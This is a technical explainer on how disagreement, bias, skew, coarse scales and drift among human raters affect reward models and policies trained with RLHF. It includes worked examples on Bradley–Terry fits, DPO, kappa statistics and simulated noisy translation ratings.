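# How disagreement and drift among human raters affect learned policies

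## How human ratings train a policy, and how ratings go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it because they cannot write a formula for a good medical answer or a good news summary, but a person who reads two versions can usually say which is better. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes such judgements as a proxy for human wishes that nobody can model precisely. Raters, also called annotators or labellers, supply these judgements. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for each prompt.

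Human raters may misread an answer, refuse on principle to give five stars, favor confident prose, or apply a very different standard in June than they did in January. Some of these errors average out over enough ratings, but others teach the policy to pursue something nobody intended. To tell them apart, we need to know how a rating changes a policy.

### From rating to policy

The simplest method uses the rater's score directly as the reward. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, worked this way: their system receives a sentence, samples one translation, and gets back a single number R, with no correct translation to learn from. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected score, and each update has roughly this form:

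change in policy ∝ (R − V) × gradient of log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives output y for prompt x, and V is the score that a second network predicts from the words so far. A translation gains probability if its score is above V and loses probability if it is below. Because R enters the update linearly, training depends in the long run on the average score an output would receive. Random scatter around that average makes individual updates more variable but does not bias them.

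Chatbot developers more often collect comparisons. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better, and the developer fits a reward model to the picks: a network that assigns each answer a number r(x, y). The fit needs an assumption about how picks depend on quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

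where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Raters split evenly between answers of equal reward, pick A about 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and about 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. Training the reward model means minimising −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), averaged over all recorded comparisons.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a developer can use disagreement among raters to estimate how far apart two answers are in reward. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the developer can infer a gap of about 1. If all 100 choose A, the data show that A ranks higher but give no finite size for the gap. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that, with unlimited data, comparisons whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry pattern determine the sizes of reward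 differences, whereas error-free comparisons determine only the order. The result depends heavily on the errors following that pattern exactly, and real raters' errors may not.

Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference policy π₀, which is the model as it stood before training on feedback. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective:

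maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and β sets the price of moving. This KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective has an exact solution:

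π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerators over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence that updates it.

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A with probability 0.2 and answer B with probability 0.8, and their rewards are 2 and 1. At β = 1 the numerators are 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and 0.8 × e ≈ 2.17, so the trained policy gives A with probability 0.40. That probability rises to 0.65 at β = 0.5 and exceeds 0.999 at β = 0.1. Adding 5 to both rewards does not change these probabilities, because the extra factor cancels when we divide by Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues show that any reward shift that depends only on the prompt leaves the choice probabilities and the best policy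 unchanged.

Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without a separate reward model. They rearrange the solution to express the reward through the policy, r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x), and put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Z(x) is the same for both answers and drops out. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, averaged over comparisons with winner w and loser l:

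−log σ( β log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)) )

With unlimited picks that favour A 73% of the time, and β = 0.5, the policy that minimises this loss again gives A a probability of 0.65. In theory, then, DPO and the reward-model method respond identically to a given pattern of rating errors. In practice, though, DPO's updates weight each comparison by how far the policy currently disagrees with the recorded pick, so a slip that records a pick the wrong way round gets the most weight where the policy already had the order right.

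### A model of one recorded rating

Psychometricians have long treated a score as depending on both the thing scored and the person scoring it. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) model a score as the sum of the state of the system in week t, the severity of rater r, and noise. Raters can differ greatly in severity. In their data on an AI agent that conducts job interviews, two reviewers of the same batches of recordings differed by 0.79 standard deviations.

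Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a finer tool, the many-facet Rasch model. For each step up the scale, say from 4 to 5, it sets the log-odds that a rater gives the higher mark:

log-odds = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − that rater's threshold for the step

Giving each rater separate thresholds lets the statistical model detect a rater who keeps to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for such differences can change how systems rank. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed scores that 15 raters had given, on a 7-point scale, to news summaries from 19 sources. On raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the automatic summarisers. After the adjustment, two summarisers trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. The researchers fitted their statistical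 model to each source separately and call the work a proof of concept, so the new ranking is more an example of what the adjustment can do than a firm result.

Neither model has a term for a mistake that all raters make together. With that term added, the rating S that rater r records for output y at time t becomes:

S(y, r, t) = round( h(q(y); r, t) + b(y, t) + e )

The true quality of the output is q(y). The function h describes how the rater uses the scale, and it always rises with quality. The error b is shared by the whole pool of raters, e is a fresh random error with an average of zero, and rounding moves the result to the nearest option on the form. In a comparison, the rater in effect computes the unrounded value for both answers and picks the answer with the larger one. Each kind of rating error corresponds to a part of this equation.

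| Error | Source in the equation | Example from rating chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | e scatters ratings, with no lean in either direction | A rater gives the same answer 3 stars on Monday and 4 on Tuesday |
| Bias | b leans one way for a whole class of outputs | Raters overrate long answers |
| Skew | h bends the scale but keeps the order | A harsh rater gives decent answers 2 stars and only superb ones 5 |
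| Coarseness | Rounding merges different qualities | A passable answer and a brilliant one both get a thumbs up |
| Difference of values | q varies from rater to rater | One rater wants blunt medical advice, another wants it gentle |
| Drift | h, b, q or the mix of raters changes over time | Raters mark down the emoji that they liked six months ago |

Variance looks different in scores and in comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a simulation that adds random error to the underlying rewards and derives the picks from these noisy rewards. Wrong picks then fall mainly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where they do the least harm. A simulation that reverses a fixed share of picks at random is harsher because it also reverses picks where one option is clearly better.

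Bias is the hardest error to detect from the data alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two familiar cases: longer answers look more helpful to raters, and raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. Developers usually check a reward model against ratings held back from training, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this check can't detect an error shared by all the raters, because the held-back ratings contain it too.

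Nguyen and colleagues give formulas for skewed and coarse ratings. With quality s on a scale from 0 to 1, a skewed rater reports s raised to the power ρ, where ρ above 1 is harsh and ρ below 1 is lenient; at ρ = 2, a middling 0.5 becomes 0.25. A coarse scale reports round(g·s)/g, and g = 1 gives thumbs up or down. Finer scales help only if raters can tell the options apart. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) report in *Rating the Raters* that the designers of a hate-speech questionnaire cut one question from five options to two because human raters' thresholds between the five were miscalibrated. When language models answered the same questionnaire, they agreed closely on a question about violence although their thresholds were out of order, so high agreement does not prove that a scale works. Forms also lose information when they require one choice from a rater who would accept several. *Validating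 LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates this forced-choice effect from genuine rater error.

Differences in raters' values are easy to mistake for random variation in their ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rating but is not available to the reward model. Its main example is the rater's identity. If 73% of raters firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B, the data look the same as if every rater chose A 73% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of 1 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Some stable disagreements come from ambiguous questions instead of values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally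 supportive.

When raters' preferences drift, the reward depends on time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) models the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t)), where x is the prompt, t is the time and σ is the logistic function. Training that ignores t treats old preferences as noise in the new ones. Ratings can also drift when no individual rater changes, because the group of raters does. In Zhang and Esposito's data, raw scores flattened after a stricter reviewer joined in May, while scores adjusted for reviewer severity rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

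### Two tests for an error

Averaging more ratings reduces error from variance but not from bias. If single ratings scatter by σ, the average of n independent ratings misses by about σ/√n, but a bias b stays the same size however many ratings are collected. Whether more ratings reduce the error from rater severity depends on how outputs are assigned. If raters receive outputs at random, their severities affect all outputs alike on average, but if a harsh rater handles most of one system's outputs, more ratings assigned the same way will not help.

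An error passes the best-policy test if it does not change which policy scores best. The test adapts an idea from Skalse and colleagues, who consider a data source sufficient for a task if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result on that task. An error can fail the accumulation test and still pass this one. For example, a rater who takes one star off everything makes the same error every time, but it gives no policy an advantage over another. A bias may also affect only outputs that training cannot exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on automatic checkers rather than human raters, describes faulty tests for programming problems that inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems.

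A rater who ranks every answer correctly can still rank policies wrongly. Suppose one policy always produces answers of quality 0.5, and another produces a 0.9 half the time and a worthless answer otherwise, for an average of 0.45. A harsh rater with ρ = 2, who squares quality, gives them average scores of 0.25 and 0.405, so the worse policy scores higher. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the exact condition under which two reward functions rank all policies alike. For single answers to prompts, the condition permits a positive rescaling and a constant shift per prompt, and squaring is neither. A policy free to give the best answer to every prompt would not be harmed, since squaring leaves the best answer on top. The KL penalty prevents the policy from doing this by holding it to a mixture of answers.

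If the raters in the example of A and B share a bias toward B's style worth 0.5 of reward, the measured gap falls from 1 to 0.5. A still ranks first, but under that penalty with β = 0.5, the trained policy gives A with probability 0.40 when it should be 0.65. Collecting more comparisons does not correct this error. If the bias is worth 1.5, B ranks first and A's probability drops to 0.08, below its value before training.

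An error in human ratings is tolerable if it only makes training slower or means that more data is needed. It corrupts the objective if training would still favor the wrong policy with unlimited ratings. Both definitions assume there is a true reward to measure the error against, which is open to dispute when raters want different things.

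## How much raters disagree with one another and with themselves

Developers never see the true reward. They see ratings, and the simplest check on those is to ask two people to judge the same outputs and count how often they match. This percentage agreement depends partly on the form: people who choose at random agree on half of all two-way comparisons but on only a quarter of four-way ones. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

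κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, and each picks the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose each rater is right with the same probability p on every pair, and one rater's errors are independent of the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73 and p is about 0.84. For balanced pairs the general formula is p = (1 + √κ) / 2. (Raters who each pick A 73% of the time, as in the earlier example of a reward gap of 1, agree on only 61% of such pairs.)

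The calculation depends heavily on the raters' errors being independent. If both raters are right 84% of the time but err on the same pairs, perhaps because confident prose misleads them both, they agree on every pair and are still wrong on 16%. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that raters are unbiased.

Uneven difficulty also makes the calculation unreliable. Raters who always get 46% of pairs right and guess at random on the other 54% also agree on 73% of pairs, but each is right only 73% of the time. Difficulty does vary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% where they had discussed the comparison. In the same project, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone were right 83%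 of the time, with independent errors, the vote should have raised it to 78%. If all the disagreement came from random guessing on hard pairs, the vote should have changed nothing. The result fits independent errors much better, though voting cannot reveal errors that labellers and researchers share.

Kappa falls when one label is rare. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, raters labelled 525 responses harmful or safe and agreed on 72.8% of them, yet their average kappa was 0.31. About a quarter of the labels were "harmful", and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on 61% of responses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares language models acting as raters, reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures for this reason.

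Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends it for data with more than two raters, missing ratings or ordered scales. On an ordered scale, a 4 against a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa also accounts for the size of a disagreement, but for two raters.

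Alpha also counts differences in harshness as disagreement, which can mislead. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored 148 submitted creative proposals. Each rater's average score fell between 3.05 and 5.36, a spread wide enough to bring alpha close to zero, but different raters' scores for teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Because every rater scored every submission, differences in harshness did not affect the comparison between teams.

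### Agreement rates in preference datasets

Early language-model work found levels of agreement close to the worked example. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, which is a kappa of about 0.47 if chance agreement is 25%. They agreed with hired labellers less often, 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, for kappas of roughly 0.17 and 0.28. Labellers on the 2020 summarisation project agreed with each other 72% of the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, the labellers who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022),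 the source of the HH-RLHF dataset, reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

Agreement is higher in later datasets, partly because their builders required it. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, accepted a batch of labels only if agreement on inspection reached 90%. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), weighted kappa on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed every annotation.

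Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 on more than 40,000 comparisons. They collected three to five ratings for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most closely, and dropped comparisons where even those three differed widely. Such selection can produce agreement even among random ratings. If five people choose between two options by tossing coins, at least three of them always match. The HelpSteer3 form had six grades of preference, and its raters had to meet strict entry requirements, so chance can't explain the whole figure. But 0.89 describes the cleaned dataset, and is weak evidence of how often two of its raters would agree on a new comparison.

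Recent studies that report agreement without such selection find much less of it. Three crowdworkers compared 50 pairs of responses for *SHARD* (2026), and their kappa on helpfulness was 0.48. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, three raters agreed on 57.6% of comparisons on average, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.23. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared each of 468 people with the average of the others who had scored the same response, and found an alpha of 0.32. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found weighted kappas from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy in the news-summary ratings they reanalysed. Many of those raters gave mostly 7s, which lowers kappa in the same way as a rare label does.

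Averaging ratings across a small panel reduces disagreement but still leaves a noticeable amount. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had panels of at least three people grade search results. The average grades from two independent panels had a rank correlation of 0.77.

Taken at face value, the AttuneBench figure implies that each rater is right about 70% of the time, but that makes little sense if the raters want different kinds of emotional support. Distinguishing mistakes from stable differences of opinion requires asking the same person the same question more than once.

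### The same rater, asked twice

Test–retest consistency is the agreement between a rater's first and second judgements of the same item. For example, *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) included five duplicate questions in the rating task and calculated a weighted kappa between each rater's two answers. Few preference datasets include such duplicates.

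Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for repeated or similar prompts. In PRISM, people talk to language models and score the replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers, to find similar prompts scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of a rater's score shifts.

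By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The overall PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. It is 54.9% in an appendix that draws on a pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold.

These rates probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same prompt and the same response, so in the others the rater may have scored one reply higher because it was better. The PluriHarms cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. For the other three, which they considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways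 to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the average score also fell between the two versions, from 79.6 to 64.7, which suggests that many raters reacted to the wording in the same way, and more ratings would not remove that part of the difference.

The cleanest evidence is also the smallest. In 44 PRISM cases, one rater gave clearly different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues had selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the sample can't show how common inconsistency is. They sorted the cases into four types:

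| Type | What happens | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the reply or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 |
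| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, in this case an unsettled one | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

The researchers inferred these types from the content, since they could not observe what the raters were thinking. They classed all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they saw no plausible basis for a preference. Other researchers might classify the cases differently.

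Non-attitudes should add variance to training if the scores vary in no consistent direction. Constructed preferences should be more dangerous, because the same feature may sway every rater. Retesting raters also fails to detect stable differences in how they understand a word such as "helpful".

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters change the majority verdict on harm. No PluriHarms rater had scored a prompt twice, so in place of test–retest consistency they used the variance of a rater's scores within one harm theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance in random sets of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. In simulations with five raters per prompt, a prompt counted as harmful if most raters scored it above 50. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped this label for 18.6% of prompts.

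The appendix gives a lower figure than the headline one. Labels flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The headline figure is close to the sum of the two.

Even the 11.3% is hard to interpret. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who marks the whole theme as harmful can look more consistent than one who distinguishes the prompts carefully. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, on which the majority flips easily. Still, the 13-point gap means that removing raters by this measure makes the remaining pool stricter as well as reducing scatter.

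### Splitting the variation

Repeated ratings from identified raters allow a more exact analysis. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the standard approach in educational testing, which divides the variance of scores among its sources. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) gives the version needed here:

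total variance = items + raters + rater-by-item differences + leftover noise

Suppose two raters each score two answers twice:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 60, 64 | 80, 84 |
| Rater 2 | 50, 46 | 50, 54 |

The overall average is 61. Rater 1 averages 72 and rater 2 averages 50, so severity moves scores by 11 points either way. Answer A averages 55 and answer B 67, so quality moves them by 6. From these two effects alone, rater 1 should give A an average of 61 + 11 − 6 = 66. The actual average is 62, which leaves a rater-by-item difference of 4 points. Noise puts repeated scores 2 points either side of their own average. The squares of these four amounts add up to 121 + 36 + 16 + 4 = 177, the variance of the eight scores. Severity accounts for 68% of it and noise for 2%. A real analysis would need far more scores and would also have to subtract the noise that remains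 in each average.

Without the second scores, the table has 60 and 80 for rater 1, and 50 and 50 for rater 2. Severity is still visible, but each score now differs from its predicted value by 5 points, and nothing in the data shows whether that difference reflects a stable opinion or a slip. PluriHarms has this limitation because it has only one score per person per prompt.

The problem is worse when each answer has only one rating. If rater 1 scores A at 60 and rater 2 scores B at 50, A looks better by 10 points, although both raters on average score B higher. A developer who assigns many answers to raters at random can still estimate severity from each rater's average, but cannot separate quality, rater-by-item differences and noise from one another. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish add that raters must overlap, because if one group scores outputs that nobody else scores, a model cannot reliably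 separate the group's severity from the quality of those outputs.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) defines a consistent rater as one whose severity varies little from one subject to another. A rater who repeats every score exactly can still be inconsistent in this sense if they are more severe with some subjects than others. A rater can be consistent even if their scores vary randomly around a constant severity.

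When a rater compares two answers, their general severity cancels out because it applies to both. Repeated judgments can still separate slips from stable disagreement. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of balanced pairs, and each repeats their own pick 90% of the time. Kappa is then 0.46 between the raters and 0.80 within each rater. If slips are independent, the kappa between the raters' settled views is 0.46 / 0.80 = 0.575, or agreement on about 79% of pairs. Removing every slip would therefore reduce disagreement only from 27% of pairs to about 21%.

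Having several identified raters judge each comparison also lets researchers estimate each rater's pattern of errors. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how likely each rater is to record A, B or a tie for each possible true preference. They have to assume that every comparison has one true preference, so their method counts a sincere minority view as an error. Having raters repeat some of their own comparisons avoids that assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and calculate that a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

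### Noise estimates without repeats

Where a dataset has no repeats, researchers can let a model look for suspicious labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a trained model's prediction and flags likely errors. The share of flagged labels varied enormously:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
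|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues call these figures estimated noise ratios, but they measure how often labels disagree with a model's predictions, and the model may be wrong. A model that guessed at random would disagree with half of all two-way labels, so the figure for SHP, whose data comes from online forums, may mean only that the model could hardly predict those labels.

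Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, which allows a rough check of Cleanlab's 39% figure. If the researchers erred as often as the crowdworkers, and independently, the crowdworkers were wrong about 25% of the time. If the researchers never erred, the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time. Both rates are lower than Cleanlab's.

A low figure doesn't guarantee good labels. If raters share a bias toward long answers, the model learns that bias too, and the program may flag the few labels that correctly favour a short answer.

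## Variance, coarseness and skew in scores used as rewards

When a policy trains directly on raters' scores, a short calculation shows what random error does to it. Suppose a rater reports s + e, where s is the score the output deserves and e is a random error that averages zero for every output. The update from one rated output then has two parts:

(s + e − V) × ∇log π(y | x) = (s − V) × ∇log π(y | x) + e × ∇log π(y | x)

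V is again the predicted score, and ∇log π(y | x) is the direction that the policy's parameters move in to make output y more likely. The first part is the update that an exact score would give. The second part averages zero because the direction is fixed for any one output and the errors cancel over repeated ratings, so the average update is the same as with exact scores.

Individual updates scatter more, however. If the error has standard deviation σ whatever the output, it adds this much to the variance of an update:

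σ² × average of ‖∇log π(y | x)‖²

The mean of n independent ratings has an error variance of σ²/n, so averaging n ratings per output divides the added variance by n.

For example, a policy might give two answers with equal probability and have a single parameter, the log-odds of the first answer. The answers' correct scores are 0.6 and 0.4, and V is 0.5. With exact scores, every update raises the parameter by 0.05 times the learning rate. Rating errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 give the updates a standard deviation of 0.1 around that value, before multiplying by the learning rate, so 31% of updates lower the parameter instead. If training uses the mean of 16 ratings, the standard deviation of the updates falls to 0.025 and only 2% lower the parameter.

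Rating 16 outputs once each reduces the effect of rating error as much as rating one output 16 times, and it also averages out the luck of which outputs the policy produced. Single ratings of many outputs are therefore the better choice if ratings are the main cost. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove the general result for tasks with many steps and a reward at each. They also show that more careful ratings are worth the cost only if the variance falls by a larger factor than the cost rises, so a review that costs twice as much has to remove more than half of the variance. Finally, they prove that a bias adds its own gradient to the average update, and that rating more outputs does not remove it.

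At the ends of a bounded scale, rating errors cannot average zero, because an output that deserves the top mark can only receive that mark or a lower one. Suppose errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and any score above 1 is recorded as 1. An output of quality 1 then averages 0.92 and one of quality 0.9 averages 0.86, so a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.06. The order can also change if some outputs are harder to judge than others. An answer of quality 0.95 that every rater scores exactly will rank above a perfect answer that averages 0.92. Collecting more ratings does not remove this bias, because it only brings the average closer to the same wrong value.

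### Simulated ratings of translations

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much these errors matter. As far as they knew, all earlier work on this kind of training had assumed that the system receives the exact score it is meant to maximise. They used TED talk transcripts translated from German and Chinese into English. The gold reward was sentence-level BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, but researchers usually multiply it by 100.

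The policy first learned from about 190,000 sentences with reference translations in each language pair. It then made one pass through about 165,000 sentences without references, learning from one score per sentence. Before using the network that predicts V, the researchers tried one that estimates the value of every possible next word, but could not get reasonable results from it. That design had worked elsewhere with reference translations and a reward after every word, neither of which a rater supplies.

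More than 95% of the sentences in the rating phase had already appeared in the first phase, so gains on them mainly reflect how well the policy uses ratings to improve translations of sentences it has already seen. A separate test set measures how far the improvement generalises. Nguyen and colleagues repeated each experiment five times.

When the scores were exact, training on ratings raised average sentence BLEU from 38.26 to 41.08 for German and from 32.79 to 33.87 for Chinese. Further training on reference translations of the same sentences instead added only 0.07 and 0.36 points. On the test set, with BLEU calculated over the whole set at once, training on ratings added 1.82 points for German and 0.86 for Chinese, while training on references added 1.48 and 1.18. Policies that had made only one pass through the first phase gained much more sentence BLEU from ratings (7.07 and 3.60 points),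 but their test set gains from references were more than twice those from ratings.

The researchers then replaced the exact score s with an imperfect one. Coarse scores followed the earlier formula round(g·s)/g, and skewed scores followed s^ρ, also given earlier. Noisy scores came from a normal distribution with mean s and variance λ·σ(s)².

To make the noise realistic, they fitted σ(s) to human ratings of 7,200 translated sentences, each scored by several crowdworkers on a scale from 0 to 100. They treated the average rating of a translation as its true quality and measured how far individual ratings fell from it. Two straight lines summarise the result:

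σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 if s is below 50, and 67 − 0.67s otherwise

Raters disagreed most about translations of middling quality. A translation with an average score of 50 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80. Setting λ to 1 reproduces the variance of the human ratings.

| Error | Range tested | Effect on the gain in sentence BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Coarseness | 11 options down to 2 | No loss with six or more options, then a steady decline |
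| Variance | 0.1 to 5 times the human level | No loss up to about 0.2 times, about 30% lost at the human level, still some gain at 5 times |
| Skew | ρ from 0.25 (lenient) to 4 (harsh) | At least 90% of the gain kept at most settings, up to 35% lost at ρ = 4 |

On the test set, very coarse, very harsh or very noisy scores also hurt performance, while the rest did little damage. Nguyen and colleagues report a gain of a point or more even when scores had only two options, which for Chinese would be nearly all of the original 1.08-point gain.

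Six options were enough because rounding adds little error. Rounding to steps of 0.2 moves a score by at most 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 if qualities are spread evenly. Human-level noise on a typical German translation has a standard deviation of about 0.24. Noise with a fifth of that variance did no measurable harm, even though its standard deviation is 0.11, nearly twice that of the rounding error.

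Researchers have interpreted the 30% loss in opposite ways. Nguyen and colleagues present their algorithm as robust to realistic ratings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites the same simulations as evidence that translation systems can handle human-level noise badly. The first interpretation seems fairer, because training kept about 70% of the gain from exact scores even though the noise on one typical German score was more than eight times as large as that whole gain.

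Part of the loss may also have come from slower learning, which more training could have made up. With exact scores, five passes through the data gained 6.73 points for German and 4.56 for Chinese, so training was far from finished after one pass. The gradient calculation predicts that noisy scores slow learning, and an experiment that stops after one pass cannot distinguish slower learning from a worse final policy.

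All three formulas depend only on the gold score, so in the simulation two translations with equal BLEU always had the same distribution of ratings, and neither could earn extra marks for being long or fluent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in real ratings probably depends on the input as well. The fitted noise also excludes any error that all the crowdworkers shared, because their average rating was treated as the truth. The simulation has no drift, since each error was kept fixed throughout training, and it does not mix raters who want different things.

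### Why very harsh scores slow training

A harsh rater who ranks every output correctly can still slow a policy's training. At ρ = 4, translations of quality 0.3 and 0.4 receive scores of about 0.008 and 0.026, so a gap of 0.1 shrinks to less than 0.02. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow whenever the reward barely separates the outputs the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them all correctly. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the reward to the power −1/3. This is the variance across the policy's own outputs, not across repeated ratings of one output. If the policy produces the two translations equally often, the harsh rater's scores have about 1/33 of the variance of a reward equal to quality, which roughly triples the bound.

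The same rater widens the score gap between outputs of quality 0.8 and 0.9 from 0.1 to about 0.25. A harsh rater may therefore hinder a weak policy but help a strong one. This is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that extreme harshness did the most damage in Chinese, where translations started from lower scores. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that different starting policies need different reward models. A coarse scale can remove the learning signal altogether if it rounds every likely output to the same score.

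### How random error restores lost detail

Variance and coarseness together can do less harm than coarseness alone. On a scale with steps of 0.2, qualities of 0.44 and 0.36 both round to 0.4. Perfectly consistent raters would give both outputs 0.4 every time, and no amount of data would separate them. Now suppose that each rater's impression varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, before they choose the nearest mark:

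| Recorded score | Quality 0.44 | Quality 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or lower | 8% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 65% | 65% |
| 0.6 or higher | 27% | 8% |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The better output now gets the higher mark more often, and the average ratings recover both outputs' qualities almost exactly. This takes more ratings, about 17 per output, before the difference between the averages is twice its standard error. Engineers use the same technique, called dithering, when they add noise to a signal before rounding it.

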